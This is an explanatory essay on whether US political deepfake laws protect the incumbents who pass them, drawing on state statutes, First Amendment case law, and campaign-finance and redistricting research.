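# Whether political deepfake laws protect the incumbents who write them

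## Political deepfake laws and the officials who write them

A political deepfake law is a statute that bans, restricts or requires labels on realistic but false images, audio or video of political figures. California and Texas passed the first ones in 2019, and 31 of the 50 US states had at least one by the November 2026 election. State legislators vote on these laws and governors sign them. Many of these officials will run for office again, and they may well be the subjects of political deepfakes themselves.

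Montana's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) expands the ordinary legal meaning of "candidate", adding that the word "also includes an incumbent or current officeholder". Its preamble lists, among the reasons for acting, the danger that false portrayals will "permanently damage an officeholder, incumbent, or candidate's reputation". Every legislator who voted on the bill was a current officeholder, which raises the question of whether such a law protects voters from fraud or officials from the people trying to replace them.

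An incumbent holds the office at stake in an election, and a challenger is a candidate running against the incumbent. Long before AI, people suspected officeholders of writing election rules to favor officeholders. This suspicion is called the self-protection critique, and its proponents fear entrenchment, a change in the rules that makes officeholders harder to remove by election. Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, applied the critique to deepfake laws in an interview with the journalist Ray Fernandez. He warned that such laws "can easily become tools to protect those in power".

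There is also a serious case that deepfake laws could help weaker candidates most. A fabricated confession to bribery deceives voters whichever candidate appears in it, and if it comes out the night before an election, nobody has time to debunk it. A sitting governor can at least call a press conference, but a challenger whom few voters have heard of may never manage to correct the lie. Legislators also write nearly all election law, good and bad, so the fact that incumbents wrote a law is not by itself evidence that it protects them.

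### What the laws do

A political deepfake is a realistic but false image, audio or video, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, that shows a political figure saying or doing something that did not happen. This excludes cartoons, which are not realistic, and embarrassing but genuine recordings, because the events happened. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 - Present* limits the term to media generated or manipulated with AI. The broader definition also covers the 2019 video to which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* traces the first state laws. In that video, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, appeared to be drunk because someone had slowed down real footage. Montana's statute covers media made with generative AI "or other digital technology", which would also include a slowed-down clip.

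Most of the statutes prohibit distributing a political deepfake unless it carries a label disclosing that someone made or altered it with AI. Montana requires the label to state that the work shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026), which uses figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, 28 of the 31 states with such laws require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning attached. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with outright bans.

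States can also combine the methods. In 2024 California passed one bill requiring labels on AI-made political advertising and another ordering large platforms to block some deepfakes and label others. A federal judge has since struck down the platform bill.

Many of the laws apply only during an election window, which MultiState says is usually the 90 days before the vote. Texas uses 30 days, and Montana's window opens 60 days before voting starts. Maryland's ban applies all year. Some states require proof that the distributor intended to deceive, while others, including Montana, also cover people who should have known that the work was a deepfake. Exemptions for satire and for news organizations are common. Prosecutors or an election agency may enforce the law, and some states give the person depicted a private right of action, which is the right to sue a violator.

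### Counting the states

Published counts of states with political deepfake laws range from 29 to 33, mostly because they use different criteria. In Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, Ryan (2026) counted 33 states that had enacted a political deepfake law at some point as of July 30, 2026, up from 28 a year earlier. The five new states were Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana, which all enacted their laws in the first half of 2026.

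Two of the 33 states no longer have their law. Massachusetts legislators passed theirs in November 2024 with an expiry date of February 2025, and the state Senate had not acted on replacement bills from the House when Curi and Deehan (2026) reported on them in August in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*. A court struck down Hawaii's law, which leaves 31 states. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for these laws, keeps a state-by-state list, *Tracker*, that also gives 31 once Massachusetts and Hawaii are removed. The group's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted Maryland as the thirtieth state, and Louisiana followed in June, which brings that total to 31 as well.

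The National Conference of State Legislatures also counts 31 states, but its list is different. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) divided the conference's August figure into 29 laws in effect and two, California's and Hawaii's, that courts had permanently barred the states from enforcing. Without California, Public Citizen's list has 30 states to the conference's 29, probably because the two organizations differ on what a law must contain to count as an election law.

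California belongs in the total because the ruling there affected a 2024 statute but not the state's 2019 law. On September 19, 2026, the governor signed a bill extending the 2019 law to January 2031 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference*, 2026). Hawaii is harder to classify. In July its legislature passed a substitute law against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent, but that law does not deal specifically with elections. On election day, November 3, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) still put the total at 31 states, which is the best current figure. It includes Montana, where a federal judge in September barred the state from enforcing its law against one political committee and its treasurer but left the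 law in force for everyone else.

### Author, subject and campaigner

Legislators who write political deepfake laws are also likely subjects of the media those laws cover, and as campaigners, they may want to use such media against others.

Marc Berman, a member of the California Assembly, wrote the state's 2019 political deepfake law and carried the 2026 bill that extended it. According to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he called the law "the floor", meaning the least a state should do.

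*States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the AI bills that states introduced and passed in the first seven months of 2024. It found lawmakers "very focused on addressing deepfakes of themselves" and less focused on AI's other potential harms to democracy. Two years later, those other harms look at least as pressing. Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fake candidate ads. They also write that Los Angeles County's registrar found people using AI to doctor footage of ballot counting during the June 2026 primary. If a legislature regulates fakes of candidates before fakes of ballot counts, that fits the critique that lawmakers write these laws to protect themselves.

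But a more innocent explanation is that legislators often regulate whatever is in the news, and the most widely seen fakes were of candidates. In 2024 a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice drew more than 129 million views after Elon Musk reposted it without a disclaimer, and California's governor referred to Musk's post when signing that year's laws.

As campaigners, legislators also have reason not to restrict deepfakes. Candidates across the political spectrum used AI-made content in the 2026 campaign, according to Axios, and incumbents were among those who got into trouble for it. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) opens with a cease-and-desist demand against Derrick Van Orden, a sitting congressman from Wisconsin. Legislators who vote to restrict deepfakes also give up a campaign tool for themselves, and a state representative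 may be a challenger for a seat in Congress in the next cycle. Some officeholders oppose the laws outright. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, went to court to block her state's law.

Incumbents' self-interest can give them reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions. On balance it probably favors restriction, because incumbents tend to have more money and better-known names, and cheap synthetic media is more useful to a campaign that has neither. This is an inference from incumbents' usual advantages, and it could be wrong if the best-funded campaigns also make the most deepfakes.

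### The First Amendment background

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply it especially strictly to speech about candidates. They first look at what distinctions a law draws. A law discriminates by content if it applies to some subjects and not others, such as election videos but not cooking videos. It discriminates by speaker if it binds some people and exempts others who distribute the same thing, as when it covers a political committee but not a television station. It discriminates by viewpoint if it treats speech differently according to the opinion expressed, for example by burdening criticism but not praise. Courts treat viewpoint discrimination as the most serious kind. It is also the most relevant to whether a law entrenches incumbents, because criticism of the officeholder is a large part of any challenger's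 campaign.

A law that discriminates by content or viewpoint generally has to survive strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling public interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, meaning roughly that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws pass, but in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Montana's deepfake law failed the test. According to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law too loosely tailored to it.

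The leading case on false speech about officials, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), began with an official suing over criticism. A local jury awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, an elected commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, over a newspaper advertisement that described the treatment of civil rights protesters and got several details wrong. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It held that a public official who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of spite. Officials can still sue over a damaging statement that the speaker knew was false.

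When Judge John Mendez blocked most of a 2024 California deepfake law, he wrote that under *Sullivan* "even deliberate lies (said with 'actual malice') about the government are constitutionally protected", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The phrase "about the government" matters because *Sullivan* protects attacks on government as an institution far more fully than knowing lies that injure a particular official's reputation. A fake video of a governor taking a bribe is arguably both.

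*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) extended the protection to parody. The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a parody without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A deepfake meant as a joke can still fool people, sometimes because the joke depends on its realism, and the decision gives less guidance on such cases.

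The First Amendment also protects some lies that defame no one. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and federal prosecutors charged Alvarez under a statute that made such claims a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six justices voted to strike the statute down. Four of them said that false speech has no general exemption from the First Amendment, but that government may punish it when it does some further, legally recognized harm, as fraud and perjury do. The other two applied a less demanding test, but they agreed that a broad ban on lying gives officials too much room to choose whom to prosecute. A state therefore cannot defend a deepfake law solely on the ground that the video is fake. It has to identify an injury and explain why true speech in reply would not cure it. Supporters of these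 laws point to videos released on the eve of a vote, which leave little time for a reply.

Courts also worry about a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear a complaint, a lawsuit or a prosecution. A satirist with a good defense, for example, may still drop a joke to avoid paying a lawyer.

### Three tests of entrenchment

People who argue about whether deepfake laws entrench incumbents often apply different tests. One may look at the text of the statute, another at who files complaints, and a third at election results.

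The text test is whether the wording favors officeholders. A statute might cover them when they are not running, give them remedies that others lack, or burden attacks but not flattery. The words that Montana's definition adds to cover officeholders may have very little effect. An incumbent seeking re-election was already a candidate, so the words matter only for officeholders who are not running, and the operative ban applies to deepfakes of a candidate or party "on the ballot".

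The use test measures whether officeholders invoke the law more than others do, relative to how often each group is the subject of deepfakes. If incumbents filed 70 percent of complaints but were also the subjects of 70 percent of deepfakes, they would be complaining at the same rate as everyone else. In Montana, three candidates filed complaints against Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose flyers added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs. Whether those complaints count as evidence of entrenchment depends on which of the three already held the office they were seeking.

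The effect test is whether officeholders gain votes or security from the law. It is the hardest test to run because it requires a comparison with the same election held without the law. Incumbents usually win anyway, so their re-election in a state doesn't show whether its deepfake law helped them.

A clause that favors officeholders may go unused for years, perhaps because a politician who sues over a video looks thin-skinned and draws more viewers to it. Even frequent use may not change any votes, since a complaint can fail, come after election day or backfire. The Montana committee faced three complaints and an official investigation in the spring. By September, it had a court order protecting the advertisements it planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

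A statute's wording and complaint record may not show whom it helps. Even if the wording is neutral and no one has filed a complaint under it, a statute could still help incumbents if volunteers on underfunded campaigns read the penalties and quietly drop lawful attack ads. Challengers could benefit from a statute whose wording favors officeholders if deepfakes do the most damage to candidates whom voters barely know.

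## The self-protection critique of campaign finance and redistricting rules

The self-protection critique developed in arguments over campaign money and district maps. Lawyers have argued it before the Supreme Court for half a century. Political scientists have had enough elections to test whether incumbents did better under the rules in question, and have found that they sometimes did worse.

### The theory

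Federal judges are unelected and serve for life, so their power to overrule an elected legislature needs justifying. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the law professor John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave most policy to legislatures and concentrate on keeping the political process open. Voters can respond to a bad tax by replacing the legislators who passed it. That remedy stops working when legislators pass a law that makes them harder to vote out, because the only people who can repeal the law are the ones who benefit from it. Ely described this failure as one in which "the ins are choking off the channels of political change". He compared the judge to a referee, who should step in when one team gains an unfair advantage but not when the wrong team scores.

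Ely's theory has had mixed success in constitutional law as a whole. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, finds that it has had the most influence in election cases, where the idea of clearing blocked channels of political change still shapes much of the law.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes gave the theory an economic form in *Politics as Markets* (1998). Parties in power, like firms that dominate a market, want to keep new competitors out, but unlike firms they also write the market's rules. Issacharoff and Pildes called the resulting barriers "lockups", a term from corporate law for devices that managers use to block a hostile takeover. One of their examples was a Minnesota law that stopped a small party from nominating a candidate whom a major party had already nominated. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1997 after weighing the small party's rights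 against the state's reasons. Issacharoff and Pildes thought the Court should have asked whether the law protected the two big parties from competition. Pildes later described competitiveness as "a key structural value that ought to inform the law of politics".

Ely worried mainly about insiders shutting out outsiders. The market version of the critique adds that rival insiders may cooperate, as two companies might agree to divide up a territory. A unanimous vote for an election law therefore does not prove that the law is fair, because Democratic and Republican incumbents may share an interest that their challengers do not.

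Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, objected in 1980 that nobody can say which political process is fair without first holding views about what people are owed, so Ely's judges would still be making value judgments. The market version has a related problem, because nobody has a convincing figure for how much competition an election should have. An honest mapmaker may draw a district where 70 percent of voters favor one party simply because of where people live. Both versions are good at identifying conflicts of interest, but whether a particular rule helps incumbents is a separate, factual question.

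### How an equal limit can have unequal effects

Critics argue that a cap on campaign spending favors incumbents, even though it usually applies to every candidate in the race. Incumbents start with name recognition because they have already won at least one election and spent years in the news. Advertising has diminishing returns, because the first mailing reaches many people who have never heard of the candidate, while the tenth reaches mostly people who have. An extra dollar of advertising therefore helps a challenger more than it helps an incumbent, so the same cap hurts the challenger more.

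Suppose 80 percent of voters know the incumbent, 20 percent know the challenger, and each $100,000 of advertising introduces a candidate to half the voters who do not yet know that candidate. If a share *u* of voters do not know a candidate at the start, then after *x* hundred thousand dollars of advertising, a share *u* × (1/2)^*x* still do not know the candidate.

| Spending | Voters who know the incumbent | Voters who know the challenger | Gap in percentage points |
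|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spends anything | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Each spends $100,000 | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Each spends $300,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 7.5 |
| Incumbent spends $300,000, challenger $100,000 | 97.5% | 60% | 37.5 |

If both candidates would have spent $300,000, a cap of $100,000 lowers the challenger's recognition by 30 points and the incumbent's by only 7.5. But if the challenger could never have raised more than $100,000, the same cap does not affect the challenger's recognition and narrows the gap from 37.5 points to 30. The critique thus depends on whether challengers would otherwise reach the cap. Incumbents raise more than challengers in most races, but the challengers who do reach the cap tend to be the ones with a chance of winning.

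A voter who learns a challenger's name may still dislike the challenger. Contribution limits also work differently from spending caps. They restrict the size of each gift but not the total, so they most affect candidates with a few rich backers and few small donors. Challengers often start out that way, though many incumbents also rely on large gifts.

### The argument before the Supreme Court

After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited contributions to federal candidates to $1,000 per election and capped candidates' spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down the spending caps. It reasoned that a donor who reaches the limit can still speak freely about the candidate, whereas a cap on spending directly reduces the amount of speech. Harvey (2019) concludes that this distinction has little empirical foundation, but courts still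 apply it.

The justices in *Buckley* gave the self-protection argument a mixed reception. They observed that equal spending caps might handicap a candidate who began the campaign without much name recognition. But they found no evidence that Congress had discriminated against challengers as a class through the contribution limits, and they were unwilling to presume it from a rule that applied to everybody.

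#### McConnell and attack advertisements

Congress passed a second major statute in 2002 that banned "soft money", the unlimited gifts that national parties had been collecting outside the federal limits. It also stopped corporations and unions from paying for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. The Court upheld most of the statute in *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission*. Justice Scalia (2003) dissented from much of that ruling, and his dissent is the best-known judicial statement of the self-protection critique.

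Scalia accepted that the statute treated incumbents and challengers alike but replied that in this field "evenhandedness is not fairness". He reasoned that if all campaigning were illegal, incumbents would win nearly everywhere on name recognition alone, and that a partial ban also favors them. He then argued that Congress had chosen restrictions that favored incumbents. Incumbents raised about three times as much regulated "hard money" as their challengers, and the statute left hard money largely alone. It severely restricted national parties, which were more likely to help challengers short of cash than incumbents. A special clause raised contribution limits for candidates facing a rich self-funded opponent, who is often a challenger, but not for those facing an opponent with a large war chest left over from earlier campaigns, who is usually an incumbent.

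The most damaging part of the opinion is a collection of remarks from the Senate floor. The government's lawyers had defended the statute as a measure against corruption, but senators had complained at length about attack ads, comparing them to "crack cocaine" and "drive-by shooting[s]". One sponsor had promised colleagues that they would see fewer such ads.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Donors prefer likely winners, so incumbents would have a large lead in hard money whatever Congress intended, and the three-to-one ratio includes many challengers who never had a chance. But Scalia's argument did not depend on bad intent. He was willing to assume that everyone who voted for the statute sincerely meant to serve the country, but he argued that sincerity is a poor safeguard because people in power come to believe that what is good for them is good for everyone else. The Court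 later adopted part of his conclusion, though not this reasoning, when it struck down the restriction on corporate and union advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010).

#### Vermont's limits in Randall v. Sorrell

Vermont's Act 64, passed in 1997, gave the Court a harder case because the legislature had taken the incumbency problem into account. The act capped spending over a two-year election cycle and limited incumbents to 85 percent of the standard cap in statewide races and 90 percent in legislative races. Its contribution limits covered the primary and the general election together.

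| Office | Spending cap | Cap for an incumbent | Largest gift from one donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | $300,000 | $255,000 | $400 |
| State senator (one-seat district) | $4,000 | $3,600 | $300 |
| State representative (one-seat district) | $2,000 | $1,800 | $200 |

Lowering the incumbent's cap by this much does little if returns to spending diminish quickly. In the example above, a cut from $100,000 to $85,000 reduces the incumbent's recognition from 90 percent to 88.9 percent, compared with 60 percent for the challenger. Still, legislators who wanted only to protect themselves probably would not have voted for a lower cap on incumbents.

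In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on both campaign spending and contributions. It rejected the spending limits under *Buckley*. On contributions, Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, accepted that legislatures normally know more about campaigns than judges do and deserve some deference. But he warned that limits set too low can keep challengers from campaigning effectively, so a law meant to make elections fairer can make them less fair. He found several "danger signs" that justified a closer examination. The limit on contributions to candidates for governor came to $200 per election, the lowest in the country and less than a sixth of the Missouri limit the Court had allowed. It also applied to political parties as well as individuals.

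Five considerations then persuaded Breyer that the limits went too far:

- They would probably cut challengers' funds in competitive races by a large amount.
- They held a whole political party to the same few hundred dollars as a single donor.
- They counted volunteers' travel and similar expenses as contributions.
- They did not rise with inflation, so challengers would depend on incumbent legislators to keep them workable.
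- Vermont had shown no special problem of corruption that called for limits this low.

The evidence on challengers came from Clark Bensen, an expert witness for the plaintiffs. He estimated that eight Republican challengers in competitive 1998 legislative races would have lost between 18 and 53 percent of their campaign income if the limits had already applied. Vermont's expert replied that fewer than 10 percent of contributions in recent elections had exceeded the new limits. Both sets of figures can be correct, because most races are cheap and one-sided, and large gifts go to the few that are close. Breyer thought the close races were the ones that mattered. Neither expert could show whether the eight challengers would have made up the difference by finding more small donors.

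Justice David Souter, in dissent, called the suspicion of incumbents "itself a proper subject of suspicion". He wrote that nobody had shown Vermont's law had entrenched anyone, and that the one competitive race in the record under the law, for mayor of Burlington, suggested that a challenger could raise enough. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed to Albuquerque, which had capped spending in city elections for most of the years from 1974 to 2001 without, as he read its history, entrenching incumbents. Justice Clarence Thomas voted to strike down the limits but criticized Breyer's method. He argued that contribution limits always weigh more on challengers, so this harm gives courts no principled way to separate permissible limits from impermissible ones. He also thought it inconsistent to distrust incumbents to adjust the limits for inflation while trusting them to choose the amounts.

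#### From Cruz to the 2026 party-spending decision

Only three justices, including Breyer, supported his reasoning about challengers, but six relied on it sixteen years later in *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022). Candidates often lend money to their own campaigns and hope to recover it from later donations. The 2002 statute barred a campaign from using more than $250,000 raised after election day to repay such loans.

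In 2012, Ted Cruz of Texas lent his campaign more than $1 million while running for an open Senate seat against a wealthier and better-known opponent. Because of this rule, he could never recover $545,000 of it, according to the Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court overturns law that barred Ted Cruz from fully recouping* (2022). In 2018, as an incumbent, he lent his campaign $260,000, which was $10,000 over the limit, for the stated purpose of bringing a lawsuit.

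Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that loans matter most to new candidates and challengers. They need money early, before donors have heard of them, and a personal loan also shows donors that the candidate is serious. The clause appeared to have changed behavior. After Congress passed it, candidates' loans began to cluster at $250,000, and the share of Senate candidates' loans for exactly that sum rose tenfold. Roberts also quoted a senator who was glad never to have faced an opponent able to write a check for $60 million. The government asked the Court to defer to Congress's judgment that the clause prevented corruption. Roberts refused, saying that deference would be "especially inappropriate" where a law may have been an effort to protect legislators from challenge.

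Justice Elena Kagan's dissent complicates the view that the clause protected incumbents from challengers. The clause let candidates spend as much of their own money as they liked. It restricted only repayment from contributions made after the election, when donors know who has won and every dollar goes to the winner personally. Losing candidates struggle to raise any money at that stage, so although removing the clause may have encouraged some challengers to lend to their campaigns, the surest beneficiaries are people who have just won office.

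In June 2026 the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* also removed limits on what parties may spend in consultation with their own candidates. Scalia had argued in 2003 that party money was especially useful to challengers, so the ruling may help them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion instead held that the only acceptable purpose for restricting campaign money is preventing the exchange of money for official favors, or the appearance of it, and that other rules already did enough to prevent this. Kavanaugh added that Congress may not limit spending to level the electoral playing field. A legislature therefore has no better legal defense for capping money to help challengers than for capping it to help incumbents.

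### What happened under the limits

Gary Jacobson supplied much of the evidence that spending caps hurt challengers. *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978) examined House races in 1972 and 1974 and found that each extra $10,000 a challenger spent was associated with a gain of a little over one percentage point of the vote. Incumbents' spending made almost no difference. If that is right, a cap low enough to bind both candidates hurts the challenger much more than the incumbent.

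These figures are weak evidence of what spending causes. Incumbents spend most when they are in danger of losing, so their spending is correlated with bad results even if it helps them. Challengers raise most when they already look likely to win, which makes their money appear more effective than it is. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno (1988) tried to correct for both tendencies and concluded that incumbents' spending wins votes too. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House rematches between the same two candidates, whose personal qualities stayed roughly constant while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained either candidate at most about a third of a percentage point of the vote. By his estimate, ordinary limits on campaign money would neither entrench nor endanger incumbents.

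Studies of contribution limits avoid some of this difficulty because they compare elections held under different rules. *Competition Policy for Elections* (2006), by Thomas Stratmann and Francisco Aparicio-Castillo, examines elections to the lower houses of American state legislatures from 1980 to 2001. States that limited contributions later had closer races, and perhaps more candidates, which contradicts the simple form of the critique. But Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo also found that the limits narrowed margins less for the incumbents who had passed them than for later incumbents. Legislators may have chosen limits they could personally tolerate. It is equally possible that established incumbents were harder to defeat under any rules.

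Fouirnaies (2020), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections*, collected the spending and legal limits of more than 70,000 candidates for the British House of Commons between 1885 and 2019. Parliament occasionally changed the formula for the limits in ways that affected only some constituencies, so Fouirnaies could compare those constituencies with the rest. Where Parliament let candidates spend more, campaigns became more expensive, fewer candidates ran, and incumbents' advantage grew, which means that lower limits helped incumbents' opponents.

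Many British candidates spend well below the legal cap. The average candidate spent 75 percent of the maximum between 1885 and 1911 and about a third of it in recent elections, according to CEPR, a European network of economists. That fits the last row of the worked example, in which the cap limits only the candidate with more money. The result may not apply directly to the United States, because British law bans paid political advertising on television and British campaigns are short.

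Brazil introduced spending limits for mayoral candidates in 2016. In most municipalities the cap was 70 percent of the most any candidate had spent there in 2012, with a floor of roughly 100,000 reais. *Money and Politics* (2022), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão, compared municipalities around the point where the floor replaced the formula, which had similar politics but caps of different strictness. It reported that stricter caps brought in more candidates, who were on average less wealthy, and made incumbent mayors less likely to be reelected. Because the national legislature wrote the rule, not the mayors, the case tests whether caps entrench incumbents but not whether incumbents write caps to suit themselves.

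Limits helped challengers in British parliamentary races and Brazilian mayoral races, and seem to have helped them in American state legislatures once the legislators who passed them had left. The evidence that limits hurt challengers comes from Jacobson's correlations and from projections such as Bensen's for Vermont. Those projections concern unusually low limits, which may well have different effects from ordinary ones, and because of the Court's decision, Vermont's limits were never tested for long. Critics were right that legislators had a conflict of interest, but that conflict was a poor predictor of which candidates gained.

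### District maps

Most American states redraw their legislative and congressional districts after each ten-year census, and in many of them the legislature draws the maps. Members can therefore choose which voters will decide their reelection. A partisan gerrymander spreads one party's voters efficiently over many districts and either packs the other party's voters into a few districts or scatters them, so the first party wins more seats than its share of the vote would suggest. An incumbent-protecting map gives each sitting member, of either party, a district full of supporters.

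In 2001, leaders of both parties in California agreed on districts that protected nearly every incumbent. Most of the state's Democratic members of Congress paid a consultant $20,000 each to look after their interests in the redistricting. One of them, Loretta Sanchez, told a newspaper that $20,000 was nothing to pay to keep a seat. In 2004, California voters filled 153 seats in Congress and the state legislature, and none changed party. Voters later transferred redistricting from the legislature to a citizens' commission through ballot measures in 2008 and 2010.

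Issacharoff treated maps like California's as market-sharing agreements in *Gerrymandering and Political Cartels* (2002). When two companies divide a territory, customers in each half lose the benefit of competition even though neither company has cheated the other. He proposed that courts presume a map unconstitutional whenever self-interested politicians drew it, which would push states toward independent commissions.

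*In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses* (2002), Nathaniel Persily's reply in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that incumbents also win at high rates in elections for governor and senator, where there are no districts to redraw, so maps cannot fully explain their success. It also defends safe districts, which give more voters a representative from the party they prefer. A map that protects both parties may divide the seats more fairly than one with many close districts, where a small swing in votes can give one party nearly all the seats. Persily also doubted that judges could find a neutral standard for how competitive districts should be. His argument is stronger as a warning about judges than as a reason to let members pick their own voters, since a commission could produce the same balance between the parties.

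The Supreme Court has never adopted Issacharoff's presumption. In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), it upheld a Connecticut plan deliberately drawn to divide the legislature's seats roughly in proportion to each party's statewide support, and it saw nothing wrong with using political data for that purpose. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court went further, holding 5–4 that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering because the Constitution supplies no manageable standard for how much partisanship is too much. One of the maps in that case came from North Carolina, where a legislator had openly proposed giving Republicans ten of the thirteen seats because he did not think eleven was possible. The majority left the matter to state courts, voters and Congress, although by Ely's reasoning judges have the most reason to step in in such cases.

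Even for redistricting, the evidence on incumbents does not fit the critique. In *The Rising Incumbent Reelection Rate* (2009), John Friedman and Richard Holden found that changes in how states redrew their maps had made reelection to the US House somewhat less likely over time, even though the reelection rate had climbed to nearly 95 percent over half a century. They compared elections just before and just after redistricting. If maps drawn to protect incumbents had caused the climb, as many commentators believed, incumbents' chances should have jumped after each redistricting by more than they had in earlier decades. Friedman and Holden suggested that legal constraints such as the Voting Rights Act had left mapmakers less freedom. On this account, maps may still protect incumbents, but they do not explain why incumbents became safer.

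The redistricting that began in 2025 shows a different motive, party advantage. Texas Republicans, at President Trump's urging, passed a new congressional map that August in the hope of gaining five seats. California's voters responded in November by replacing the commission's map with one that Democrats expected would gain them up to five. Missouri's Republican legislators broke up the Kansas City district that Emanuel Cleaver, a Democrat, had held for two decades. The mapmakers aimed to remove the other party's incumbents, and their own incumbents often had to give up some friendly voters so the party could win a neighboring district. Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate, however, voted down a new map that December. Officeholders' interest in party advantage can conflict with their interest in the safety of their own seats, and the phrase "protecting incumbents" tends to hide this conflict.

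### How far the critique applies to deepfake laws

Redistricting can directly change who wins by moving enough voters across a district line, even if nobody changes their mind. A spending cap works less directly, but it limits every candidate by a known amount, so an expert can use old accounts, as Bensen did, to work out how much each candidate would have lost. A deepfake law sets no such amount, and it also binds outsiders such as advocacy groups, comedians and anonymous individuals. Its effect on a race depends on who makes political deepfakes, whom they depict and whether voters believe them.

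The argument from name recognition does not transfer easily to deepfake laws either. A low spending cap hurts challengers because it stops them from introducing themselves to voters. A deepfake that puts false words in an incumbent's mouth does not introduce the challenger. Under a deepfake law, challengers can still buy advertisements, knock on doors and quote the incumbent's real record. They can lose a cheap means of attack, along with any lawful satire and criticism the law chills.

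Deepfake laws might help challengers more than incumbents if deepfakes do the most damage to candidates whom voters barely know. Suppose a law prevents 100 deceptive deepfakes, 70 of incumbents and 30 of challengers. If each one would have made its subject lose the same number of votes, incumbents gain more from the law. If each one would have made a challenger lose more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as many votes as an incumbent, challengers gain more. These numbers are invented, but any claim about whom the laws protect depends on assumptions about how often each kind of candidate is targeted and how much damage each deepfake does.

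Scalia's complaint about attack ads applies to deepfake laws better than anything else in the campaign finance cases. The advertising rule in the 2002 statute, like many deepfake laws, applied to speech that identified a candidate in the weeks before a vote, and its Senate supporters were tired of being attacked in ads. Officials humiliated by a video may sincerely confuse their own injury with the public's, just as Scalia said. But the 2002 rule covered accurate ads as well as false ones, so it plainly deprived voters of useful information. A deepfake law deprives them of much less if it covers only convincing fabrications, and of more if it also covers obvious jokes and trivial edits.

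Breyer's reading of the Vermont evidence also applies to deepfake laws. Vermont's expert found hardly any effect on the average campaign because the effect was in the few close races. Counting complaints across a whole state could hide a deepfake law's effect in the same way, since a single well-timed complaint against a challenger's supporters in a tight race may matter more than a dozen in races where the incumbent leads by 30 points. The finding by Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo suggests also comparing the legislators who voted for a deepfake law with those who win office later. If the law helps only the legislators who voted for it, it looks like self-protection, but if it helps incumbents in general, the cause may be some feature of incumbency that those legislators never thought about.

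Ely and Issacharoff's greatest worry about district maps was that the people who benefit from one map go on to draw the next. Deepfake laws also lack this feature, since they change nobody's district and don't alter how many votes opponents need to repeal them. Opponents can also challenge deepfake laws in federal court under the First Amendment, whereas federal courts have been closed to claims of partisan gerrymandering since *Rucho*.

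## Earlier laws against false political speech and the officials who used them

Older laws against false political statements are a closer precedent for deepfake laws than campaign finance rules or district maps, which affect elections without regulating what anyone says about a candidate. Records of complaints under these older laws show who complained, about what, and how close to an election.

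### The Sedition Act of 1798

In July 1798, when the United States was close to war with France, President John Adams signed the Sedition Act. Its main clause, reproduced by DocsTeach, the National Archives' education site, made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president, with intent to defame them or stir up hatred of them. The clause did not mention the vice president, so, as the National Constitution Center points out, the act criminalized criticism of Adams but not of Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition and would run against Adams in 1800. The act expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of Adams's term, so it would not protect Jefferson if he won.

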